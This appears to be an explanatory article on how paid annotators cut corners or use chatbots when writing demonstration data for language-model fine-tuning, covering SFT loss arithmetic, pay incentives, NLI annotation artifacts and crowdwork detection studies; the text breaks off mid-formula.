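# Low-effort and chatbot-written demonstrations from paid annotators

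## What is demonstration data, and why would its writers save effort?

Demonstration data is text that people write to show a language model how to answer. Each item pairs a prompt (a question or an instruction) with an example answer, which the developer trains the model to imitate. Most of the writers are paid and work under time pressure, and since late 2022 they have had access to chatbots that can produce a passable answer in seconds. Some writers submit less than the task requires, some reuse the same wording across prompts, and some paste in a chatbot's answer. The model learns from these answers just as it does from careful ones, so anyone who trains a model on paid writing has reason to ask how common such shortcuts are.

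### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue text, which is a different skill from answering questions. Given "What are the symptoms of anaemia?", a pretrained model may well continue with more exam questions, because exam questions often come in lists.

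InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI, is the historical example of how to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits contractors and sells their work to AI developers). The contractors wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. Later they made comparisons, judging which of several model answers to the same prompt were better.

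The demonstrations covered 12,725 training prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and OpenAI's customers submitted 1,430. The total somewhat overstates the amount of writing, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then made more than one training item from it. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on this material in sixteen passes through the whole set, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

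For the comparisons, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the contractors made far more comparisons than demonstrations. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Demonstrations alone accounted for a good part of the gain. Models trained only with SFT already beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt.

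### What the loss function sees

SFT works by lowering a number, the loss. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₜ for the tokens of the demonstration. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the loss adds up a penalty for each token that the writer actually wrote:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

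Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the written token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty over all demonstrations, which makes the written tokens more probable.

The formula contains a prompt, a text and a model. It has no term for how long the writer took, whether the answer is true, or whether a better one existed. Suppose ten people answer the same prompt, and seven give a reasoned reply while three write the same stock sentence. If a model with enough capacity is trained on only those ten answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.3. So the model learns to produce both careful and careless answers, about as often as they appear in the data, rather than blending them into answers of middling quality. Real training is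 messier, since each prompt usually has one demonstration and the model generalizes across prompts. A developer can remove bad answers before training, but someone has to recognize them first.

A comparison enters training through a different formula. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where *y*⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison does carry the information that some answer is worse than another, and this gives a developer a way to push back against careless habits that the model picked up in SFT. There is a limit to how hard it pushes. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty during reinforcement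 learning for every token on which the model drifted away from its fine-tuned version, so the demonstrations went on exerting a pull after the stage that used them had ended.

### Who writes the answers, and for how much

InstructGPT's contractors were a small group that received close attention from the researchers. They had passed a screening test that included writing demonstrations, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair.

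The trade has since grown a great deal. On open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where crowdworkers pick up short tasks, requesters pay by the piece. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered 1 dollar for a summary that they expected to take about four minutes. AI companies mostly go through data vendors. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the vendor Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day. That is more than 130 dollars a day each on average.

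Hourly rates vary widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a page meant to attract applicants, puts mid-level work, which includes writing and evaluating responses, at 25 to 53 dollars an hour. In *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*, the labour journalist Nolan relays a magazine report of workers whose rate for the same tasks fell from 30 dollars to 16. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a median of 15 dollars an hour among 160 data workers in the United States. The union has a stake in the result, and its survey covers data work in general, such as rating search results, so the median can't be taken as the wage for demonstration writers.

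The posted rate also leaves out unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British contractor for Scale AI's platform Outlier who started at 15 dollars an hour. Over three months he spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, which at the starting rate averages 11.25 dollars an hour. Two thirds of the union's respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time.

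Contractors still write example answers, though often as one part of a larger job. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a former content marketer (pseudonym Katya) who worked on a Mercor project with several hundred people. They wrote questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what makes an answer ideal. A single task took hours. Her managers referred only to "the client" and never told her what the data was for, so we can't tell from her account whether any model was trained to imitate those answers directly or whether the client used only the lists.

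### The arithmetic of a shortcut

A simple model captures the incentive. Let a task pay *w* dollars and take *t* minutes when the worker does it properly, or *s* minutes with a shortcut. Let *p* be the chance that the collector of the data notices the shortcut, and *C* the cost to the worker if that happens, counting both the refused payment and any future work that disappears. Honest work then earns *w*/*t* per minute, and the shortcut earns (*w* − *pC*)/*s* on average. The shortcut comes out ahead whenever

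$$pC < w\left(1 - \frac{s}{t}\right)$$

A worker who spends four minutes on the task that pays 1 dollar earns 15 dollars an hour. Finishing it in two minutes raises that to 30 dollars an hour, and the right-hand side of the inequality is then 50 cents. If the most a worker can lose is that dollar, the collector has to catch half of all shortcuts to cancel the advantage. A collector who catches one in twenty needs a penalty of 10 dollars, which is 40 minutes of honest pay. If a chatbot cuts the task to one minute, the worker earns 60 dollars an hour, and the break-even penalty rises to 15 dollars at the same rate of detection.

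All this assumes that another task is waiting. When the queue is empty, the value of two saved minutes depends on what the worker can do with them elsewhere.

Even annotators paid by the hour have a reason to rush when vendors limit the time for each task, as they often do. Without a limit, a fast worker merely finishes sooner. Contractors told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier lowered the rate once they ran over the allotted time, and that on some projects they received nothing if a task was still unfinished when the extra time ran out. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* recalls a client that cut the time per task and withheld pay for overruns. If a task pays 15 dollars for one hour but takes an hour and a half to do carefully, a careful writer earns 10 dollars an hour when pay stops at the hour, and nothing when an overrun voids the task. A writer who cuts corners to finish on time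 gets the full 15 dollars. Time limits this tight may not be rare. More than half of the union's respondents who worked to an estimated task time said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

What a worker loses if caught, *C*, is smaller when they expect little future work, and many contractors can't expect much. Katya's project paused two days after she joined and never resumed. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpted went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, hired and dismissed each time. But a ban from a large vendor rules out every later project there, and a well-paid specialist has more to lose from a ban than a crowdworker on a 1-dollar task. Vendors also watch workers closely. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software before she could begin, which presumably raises *p*.

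These accounts of vendor work come from interviews, many of them anonymous, with people willing to talk to a reporter. They show that such conditions exist, but not how many contractors work under them. Most of AlgorithmWatch's interviewees wrote prompts or judged answers, which is similar to writing demonstrations but not the same.

### Why writing tempts more than choosing

Writing a demonstration takes longer than comparing answers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which reports on a project that collected both kinds of data for book summaries, puts a demonstration at 6.5 minutes and a comparison at 2.3 minutes, provided the annotator makes three comparisons after reading the passage once. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes. A shortcut can therefore save an annotator more time on a demonstration than on a comparison, and it removes the most tiring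 work.

Annotators can also skip the work of a comparison by clicking at random, which may save as large a share of the honest time as faking a demonstration does. The bigger difference between the two tasks is in *p*. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Random clicks between two answers agree with a colleague's choice about half the time, and that gap is hard to miss over a hundred shared comparisons. No such check exists for demonstrations. Two honest writers will never produce the same paragraph, so the collector can't learn anything from a mismatch between their texts, and a chatbot's answer is usually fluent and on topic. A worker could also ask a chatbot to make the comparison, and might pass the agreement check that way, but would have to paste in the prompt and all the answers to save a couple of minutes.

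### Satisficing, and four ways to save effort

The arithmetic describes a worker who weighs money against risk, but much low effort involves no such calculation. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for settling on the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. Respondents who tire of a survey may think a little less about each question and take the first acceptable option. In stronger cases they stop thinking about the questions and tick the same box down the page. Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation decline. Writing a demonstration is a hard task, and the writer decides when the answer is good enough. Motivation can also help the collector: 18 of the 19 contractors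 in the InstructGPT survey said they enjoyed the work, and people like that may write carefully at 15 dollars an hour even if they could earn 30.

Annotators can save effort in several ways, which leave different traces in the data. Suppose the prompt asks how a tenant can dispute a deduction from a deposit. *Shortening* means writing two sentences when the task called for a full explanation. A short answer alone isn't proof of shortening. Half of the demonstrations on InstructGPT's contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, but some of those prompts could be fully answered in one word, such as those asking for the sentiment of a tweet. *Templating* means reusing the same wording across prompts with small changes. For example, the answer about the deposit might have the same opening and closing advice as one about a delayed flight, with the nouns swapped.

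*Undisclosed chatbot use* means submitting text as one's own work when a language model wrote some or all of it. The text can look better than what the worker would have written unaided, whereas a reader can often see the missing effort in shortened or templated answers. *Permitted model help* covers drafts or suggestions from a model that the collector offers or allows, such as a draft answer about the deposit that the worker checks and corrects. The result may match an undisclosed chatbot answer word for word, but the collector knows where it came from and can set the pay accordingly, label the item, or leave it out of the training set.

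## How do annotators cut corners without a chatbot, and what does a model learn from it?

Crowdworkers took shortcuts in writing tasks long before they had chatbots. The best-documented case is natural language inference (NLI), a classification task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). To build a dataset, researchers give a crowdworker a premise and ask for three hypotheses, one for each label. This is very different from writing a full answer to a user's question, since the sentences are short and the systems trained on them only learn to pick a label. But in both tasks, paid workers invent text and decide for themselves when it is good enough, and the NLI labels make their habits easy to measure.

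### Three labels and three recipes

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines two such datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailed sentence, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on a loading dock. In the neutral sentence, the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and in the contradiction, she is not taking money for any of them. All three sentences are correct, but a worker can write similar ones for almost any premise by dropping the gender and exact numbers, adding a motive, or inserting a "not".

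The same recipes appear in the word counts. Entailed sentences often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which probably replaced a dog, a guitar and a beach. Contradictions are rich in "nobody", "no" and "never". They also use "sleeping", which contradicts any caption in which somebody is doing something, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To find such words, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

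$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs equally often under each scores 0, and a word that occurs under only one scores log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers first added 100 to every count to keep rare words off the top of the list. Even the words most strongly associated with a label appear in a small share of the sentences, so workers must have used many different tricks.

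To measure how well these tricks together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The classifier was not given the premise, which is needed to answer the question properly, yet it picked the right label for 67.0 percent of the SNLI test sentences, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it reached 53.9 percent on one test set and 52.3 percent on another, compared with about 35 percent for guessing.

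Length was also a clue. Neutral sentences in SNLI had a median of 9 tokens, while 60 percent of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Every word came from the premise in 8.8 percent of the entailed sentences, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Deleting words from the premise is about the fastest way to write a sentence it entails.

The researchers suggest that workers used these tricks to write quickly, which is plausible, though they give no figures for how long anyone took. The instructions may also have encouraged the tricks. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs running through a field, where the entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors" and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". Workers who wrote more sentences like these may have believed that this was what the researchers wanted.

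A reviewer who reads one item at a time will find nothing wrong, because each sentence is fine on its own. The problem is a pattern across the whole dataset, and models trained on it learn that pattern. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sentences into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, then retested three of the strongest NLI models of the time on each group. The best model scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. Some sentences in the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the annotators' tricks may not explain the whole gap.

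Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word then appears mostly under the other two labels and becomes a new, misleading clue for them.

### Personal style and borrowed wording

A dataset can also reflect the habits of a few workers who wrote much of it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, for which they knew who had written each item. In CommonsenseQA, the five busiest of 132 workers wrote about 70 percent of the 11,096 questions. One person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

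The researchers trained BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, to tell from a question alone whether one of the five busiest workers had written it, and which one. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a worker's questions that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and where 1 is perfect. On CommonsenseQA, the F1 scores for these workers were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MultiNLI, where 380 people wrote more than 400,000 items, the scores were below 0.5.

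They then tested BERT on questions by workers who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size, in all five groups of workers. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell for only about half of the groups. Some workers may write harder questions, so the researchers also moved 10 to 30 percent of the questions by each of the five busiest workers into the training set, one worker at a time. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of the worker's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had done worse because it hadn't seen that worker's way of writing. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

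Careful writers have recognizable styles too, so style alone isn't evidence of low effort. But one prolific contractor's habits can appear in a sizeable part of a demonstration set. If someone writes a quarter of the answers and opens them all the same way, a quarter of the training items share that opening.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trace much of the repetition to the people who commission the data. They read the example items in the workers' instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. On average, about 73 percent of a dataset's examples shared a single pattern of two to four words, and 60.5 percent of what the workers then wrote followed it. In one part of a dataset about time, all three example questions used "How long", as did 87.6 percent of the questions that workers submitted.

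Questions about duration are likely to begin with "How long" even when the writer has seen no examples, so for two of the datasets the researchers compared questions that people wrote with and without examples in the instructions. The pattern was much rarer without them. Showing more examples doesn't reliably prevent copying. In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions' examples, and four of those five gave workers at least ten examples.

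Models trained only on items with the pattern did worse on test items without it. The smaller models averaged an F1 score of 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it, while the larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. When the training data also included the other items, the gaps shrank to 4.0 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones, so a minority of varied items helped a lot, at least on these tasks.

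### Do current models still use the clues?

The models in those experiments are tiny by present standards. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, put eight large language models through NLI tests, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted every noun from the sentence pairs and asked for the label anyway. A pair without nouns conveys little about what is going on, but a "not" or a "never" is still there. The measure was the share of above-chance performance that survives:

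$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here *s* is the score with or without the change and *c* is the score from guessing. The seven models that answer directly kept 36 to 70 percent on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, with 43 percent on MultiNLI and 38 percent on ANLI.

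MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. To rule this out, the researchers built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. In 168 of them the hypotheses imitate MultiNLI's style, and in 148 they avoid the best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models did better on the items in MultiNLI's style, keeping 50 to 75 percent, than on the others, where they kept 37 to 57 percent. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested did better on the items that avoid the clues.

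These results call for caution because two other language models wrote the new hypotheses, and a single volunteer checked the label for most items. On MultiNLI itself, the link between clues and surviving accuracy was also clear in only three of the eight models. The models don't depend on the clues, since they scored 93 to 98 percent on intact items that avoid them. So current models can work out the inference, but still rely on the writers' habits when other information is missing.

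### What Meta reported about its demonstrations

An NLI model can use a worker's trick as a clue to the label, but SFT trains a chatbot to produce the worker's text itself, so the trick can appear in what the chatbot writes. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of that name, discusses this unusually openly.

Meta's researchers began SFT with public instruction data and found much of it lacking in diversity and quality. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller set of prompts and answers, both written by annotators hired through vendors. They stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations. They also observed that different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance", but published no figures and named no vendors. Vendors may differ in pay, instructions, skill or effort, and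 the paper doesn't separate these causes.

The researchers compared 180 handwritten answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They give no win rate, and the sample covers only about one in 150 of the demonstrations. Still, the result is roughly what one should expect from a model trained to imitate its writers.

*Llama 2* reports that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that a fine-tuned model learns this variety along with "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". The paper doesn't estimate how much of the annotation was poor, or how much of that came from low effort rather than a lack of skill.

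### How a fifth of the answers becomes a fifth of the output

Careless text can matter even when there is little of it. Suppose a developer has 100 demonstrations for prompts of one kind. Eighty are careful answers of 150 words each, and twenty are copies of the same 30-word template. If every word counts as one token, the careful answers supply 12,000 tokens and the templates 600, so the templates make up only 4.8 percent of the tokens in the loss.

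But each answer has exactly one first token, and 20 of the 100 first tokens belong to the template. Assume that no careful answer starts with the same word. As with the stock sentence in the earlier example of ten answers, the best probability for the template's first word is its share of the data, 0.2. In the training data the other 29 words always follow, so each of them gets a probability close to 1, and

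$$P(\text{template}) \approx 0.2 \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = 0.2$$

The model therefore produces the template about one time in five. This holds even if some careful answers begin with the same few words as the template, because the two then diverge later in the sentence.

A developer who watches the average loss won't notice the templates, because they make the loss per token slightly lower. Uncertainty about which kind of answer comes next adds 0.50 nats to the loss per answer (−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8), or 0.004 per token over an average answer of 126 words. But once the model has learned the template, the rest of it adds almost no loss, which lowers the average by more than 0.004 in any realistic case.

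How the training code averages the loss also matters. The calculation above gives every token the same weight. Suppose the code first averages within each answer, so that a short answer counts as much as a long one. Each template token then weighs five times as much as a token in a careful answer, and the best probability for the template's first word becomes

$$\frac{0.2/30}{0.2/30 + 0.8/150} \approx 0.56$$

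With the same data, the model would now give the template more than half the time.

Sampling settings can raise the rate too. Developers often run chatbots at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose the template's opening word has a probability of 20 percent, and the careful answers open with ten other words at 8 percent each. The template's word is the most likely because every copy starts the same way, while the careful answers vary. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the template's share to 0.04 / (0.04 + 10 × 0.0064), or 38 percent. At a temperature of zero, the template would appear every time.

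The example also treats all prompts alike, but writers probably use a template more often when a prompt is difficult, as research on satisficing would predict. A model can learn that pattern too. If all twenty templates were written for prompts among the hardest forty, a model that can recognize hard prompts may answer half of them with the template, even though a full answer is worth most on hard prompts.

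### Removing the tail with comparisons

After the check of 180 answers, Meta's researchers put more of their annotation effort into comparisons. They eventually collected 1,418,091, about 51 for every demonstration. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, received an answer from each of two variants of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was, without having to write an answer. The comparisons came in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, the researchers collected fresh ones on the latest model's answers, because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on kinds of answers it wasn't trained on.

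According to *Llama 2*, the reward model soon learned to give low scores to the worst answers. A plot of successive versions of the chat model shows these answers gradually disappearing. This is Meta's account of its own model, and the paper doesn't track any particular bad habit from the demonstrations to the final version.

The worked example suggests why comparisons should help, and why they might stop helping once the template becomes rare. If a model gives the template one time in five, 32 percent of random pairs contain one template and one careful answer (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so annotators will often see the two side by side. Once the rate has fallen to 2 percent, fewer than 4 percent of pairs contain both, so what remains of the habit receives little correction.

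Some bad answers are also easier to spot than others. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of the helpfulness comparisons where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent, barely above chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A bare template should therefore be easy to spot next to a full answer, but a vague answer of normal length is much harder to spot next to a slightly more specific one.

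### Do longer demonstrations make a better model?

Annotators who shorten their answers leave no repeated wording behind. Whether the shortening harms a model depends partly on whether longer demonstrations are better training data. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 items with the longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on three other datasets: all of Alpaca, the 1,000 Alpaca items that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest (AlpaGasus), and LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers partly selected from web forums and partly wrote themselves. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions.

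| Training data | Average length of training answers (tokens) | Average length of the model's answers (tokens) | GPT-4 preferred the "1,000 longest" model / the model in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 51.4 | 86.1 | 72.4% / 15.2% |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 items | 63.7 | 99.7 | 67.7% / 15.8% |
| LIMA, 1,000 items | 531.3 | 212.2 | 46.3% / 28.3% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 256.8 | 225.1 | – |

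GPT-4 may be biased toward long answers when it acts as a judge, so Zhao and colleagues also asked people to judge and told them to ignore length. In 425 comparisons with the model trained on all of Alpaca, people preferred the "1,000 longest" model 71.0 percent of the time. The researchers also prevented the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made all the lengths similar, and the "1,000 longest" model still won. That control is weak, since a model forced to continue past its normal stopping point will probably produce filler. A fairer version used another pretrained model, Mistral-7B, and asked in the prompt for a certain number of paragraphs. The answers then averaged 197 tokens for Alpaca and 184 for the "1,000 longest" model, which won again.

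Results were less favourable on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of 10. Llama-2-7B scored higher when trained on the 1,000 longest answers than on all of Alpaca (3.96 against 3.74), but the larger Llama-2-13B scored slightly lower (5.32 against 5.40). Length alone isn't enough, because LIMA's training answers were twice as long and did worse in the direct comparison. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the 1,000 longest answers to improve their style and structure, the model trained on them raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another automated test, from 3.16 to 6.00 percent, even though the model's own answers became slightly shorter.

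Because a model wrote Alpaca's answers, the experiment shows an effect of length but can't show one of a paid worker's effort. Choosing the longest answers also selects prompts that call for long answers, such as a request for a travel plan, whereas a worker who cuts corners writes less than the given prompt needs. A direct test would train one model on full answers and another on shortened answers to the same prompts.

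Newer work has a similar difficulty. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted two large instruction datasets by the ratio of answer length to prompt length. They split each into three parts with equal token counts and fine-tuned two pretrained models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each part. Training on the part with the highest ratios produced the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The ratio was also a more reliable guide than total length or the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer.

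Part of this is arithmetic, because most of the training signal comes from the answer tokens and the budget counted prompt tokens too. A budget of 1,000 tokens contains 900 answer tokens when the ratio of answer tokens to prompt tokens is 9 to 1, but 500 when it is 1 to 1. The ratio also depends on the kind of task, and single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions rank at the bottom. When a language model graded the trained models' answers, the scores for the three parts overlapped heavily, and each training run used only one random seed. Necula and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a universal filter, because it may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

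Longer answers can also be less accurate. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods on three reasoning datasets. On two of them, models that wrote longer answers were generally more accurate. On the third, standard supervised fine-tuning produced the longest answers and was substantially less accurate than the other methods, while the most accurate model wrote relatively short answers.

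### When a short or repeated answer is right

Some prompts need only a few words, so a short answer to them is not a sign of low effort. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports answer lengths on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are mostly names and other brief facts. A small Llama model's answers averaged 7.07 tokens before fine-tuning with a common method that uses little compute, and 4.66 tokens afterward, with much less variation in length. Readers also prefer concise summaries, and Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on the 1,000 longest answers stayed effective at summarization, so training on long demonstrations need not make a model worse at tasks that call for brevity.

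Repeated wording can be deliberate too. LIMA aimed for a uniform response style to give the model a consistent manner, and refusals can reasonably start the same way each time. A template is a fault when it doesn't address the prompt. For example, if a tenant asks how to dispute a deduction from a deposit, a polite paragraph about contacting the relevant party leaves out the steps and the deadline they need.

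Short answers, whether right or careless, also teach a model when to stop. A demonstration normally ends with a special token that marks the end of the answer, and the model learns to predict that token like any other. A one-word reply to a question about a capital city trains the model to stop after one word on similar questions, and the two sentences about the deposit train it to stop after two sentences when someone asks for legal steps. A filter that deletes all short answers would remove both, and would keep an answer that a writer had padded to reach the minimum length. To tell good short answers from careless ones, a reviewer has to read the prompt and work out what a full answer would contain, which is much of the work the writer was supposed to do.

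## How often do crowdworkers use chatbots for writing tasks?

Word counts and repeated phrases are little help in detecting chatbot use, because a chatbot can write a full-length answer that fits the prompt. Researchers have estimated the share of texts or workers that involved a chatbot by training software to recognize chatbot text, logging what workers type and paste, or asking them. The best-known estimates, for short summaries of medical papers in the summer of 2023, are a third or somewhat more. Later estimates for survey answers range from 8 percent on one platform to 84 percent on another.

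### Forty-six summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky and colleagues made the first of these estimates with the 1-dollar summarization task mentioned earlier. Around 1 June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize one of 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in at least 100 words. The instructions didn't mention chatbots. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

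The researchers chose this task because summarizing a medical abstract is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot, so if workers used chatbots at all, they were likely to do so here. They also had summaries that no chatbot could have written, because two of the researchers had run a longer version of the same task for a study published in 2019.

Ready-made detectors worked poorly on this material. The commercial detector GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model as their own classifier. They trained it on the 16 human-written abstracts and 128 human-written summaries from the older study, and on 320 summaries by ChatGPT. They prompted ChatGPT with the task's own instructions because they had seen in the logs that workers often copied them. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time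 on summaries held back from training, and 97 percent of the time when the researchers held back whole abstracts, so that the subject matter was new as well.

The classifier estimates the probability that a chatbot wrote each new text, and researchers must choose a cutoff above which a text counts as chatbot-written. With a cutoff of 50 percent, it labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as chatbot-written, or 46 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 31 to 61 percent). With a cutoff of 98 percent, it labelled 15, or 33 percent (interval: 20 to 45 percent). The paper's headline range of 33 to 46 percent therefore shows how the result changes between the two cutoffs, and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 46 texts.

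The researchers then compared the labels with records of pasting, which the classifier hadn't used. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries and typed the other five entirely. At the stricter cutoff, the classifier labelled all five typed summaries as human. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because even if pasting had nothing to do with the labels, all five would be among the 31 human-labelled summaries about one time in eight.

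Pasting doesn't prove chatbot use, because many workers pasted sentences from the abstract and rearranged them. So the researchers measured the longest passage that each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, this passage was less than 10 percent as long as the abstract. The classifier labelled ten of those 13 as chatbot-written, compared with five of the other 28. Pasted text that isn't in the abstract most likely came from a chatbot, so this comparison is better evidence that the classifier works than the five typed summaries are.

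### A larger sample on Prolific

A month later, much of the same team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform geared toward academic research, with co-authors from Microsoft and Prolific. They published the results in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). In the first of its two studies, 161 workers, paid 9 pounds an hour, each summarized one abstract, again without any instruction about chatbots. (The 2023 preprint by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues reports 168 workers but the same estimates.)

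This time the researchers trained the classifier on more summaries, 724 of the older human ones and 1,440 new ones from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They calculated the prevalence in three ways, explained below, and got 33.3, 35.2 and 35.4 percent. The confidence intervals all lie between 25 and 43 percent.

At the same 50 percent cutoff, the figure on Mechanical Turk was 46 percent. The intervals overlap, so we can't conclude from these samples that workers on the two platforms used chatbots at different rates that summer. However, 89 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk copied and pasted, compared with 53 percent on Prolific.

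The logs again supported the classifier, which labelled 55 percent of the Prolific summaries with copy-pasted text as chatbot-written, but only 9 percent of the others.

### From flagged texts to a true share

Classify-and-count, the simplest of the three methods, calculates the share of texts with a probability above the 50 percent cutoff. It counts a text at 51 percent the same as one at 99 percent.

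The second method adds up the probabilities. Three texts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 count as 1.8 chatbot texts, whereas the cutoff would count two. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a chatbot wrote about 60 percent of the texts with a probability of 0.6. The researchers rescaled the classifier's output to improve its calibration, but the preprint still reports a calibration error of 0.782 after rescaling, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. That number may be a mistake, since a classifier that got nearly every test item right could hardly be that far off, but it is a reason not to rely on this estimate alone.

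The third method corrects the simple count for the classifier's known errors. Let π be the true share of chatbot texts, *d* the detection rate (the share of chatbot texts that the classifier flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of human texts that it flags by mistake). The share of all texts that it flags is then

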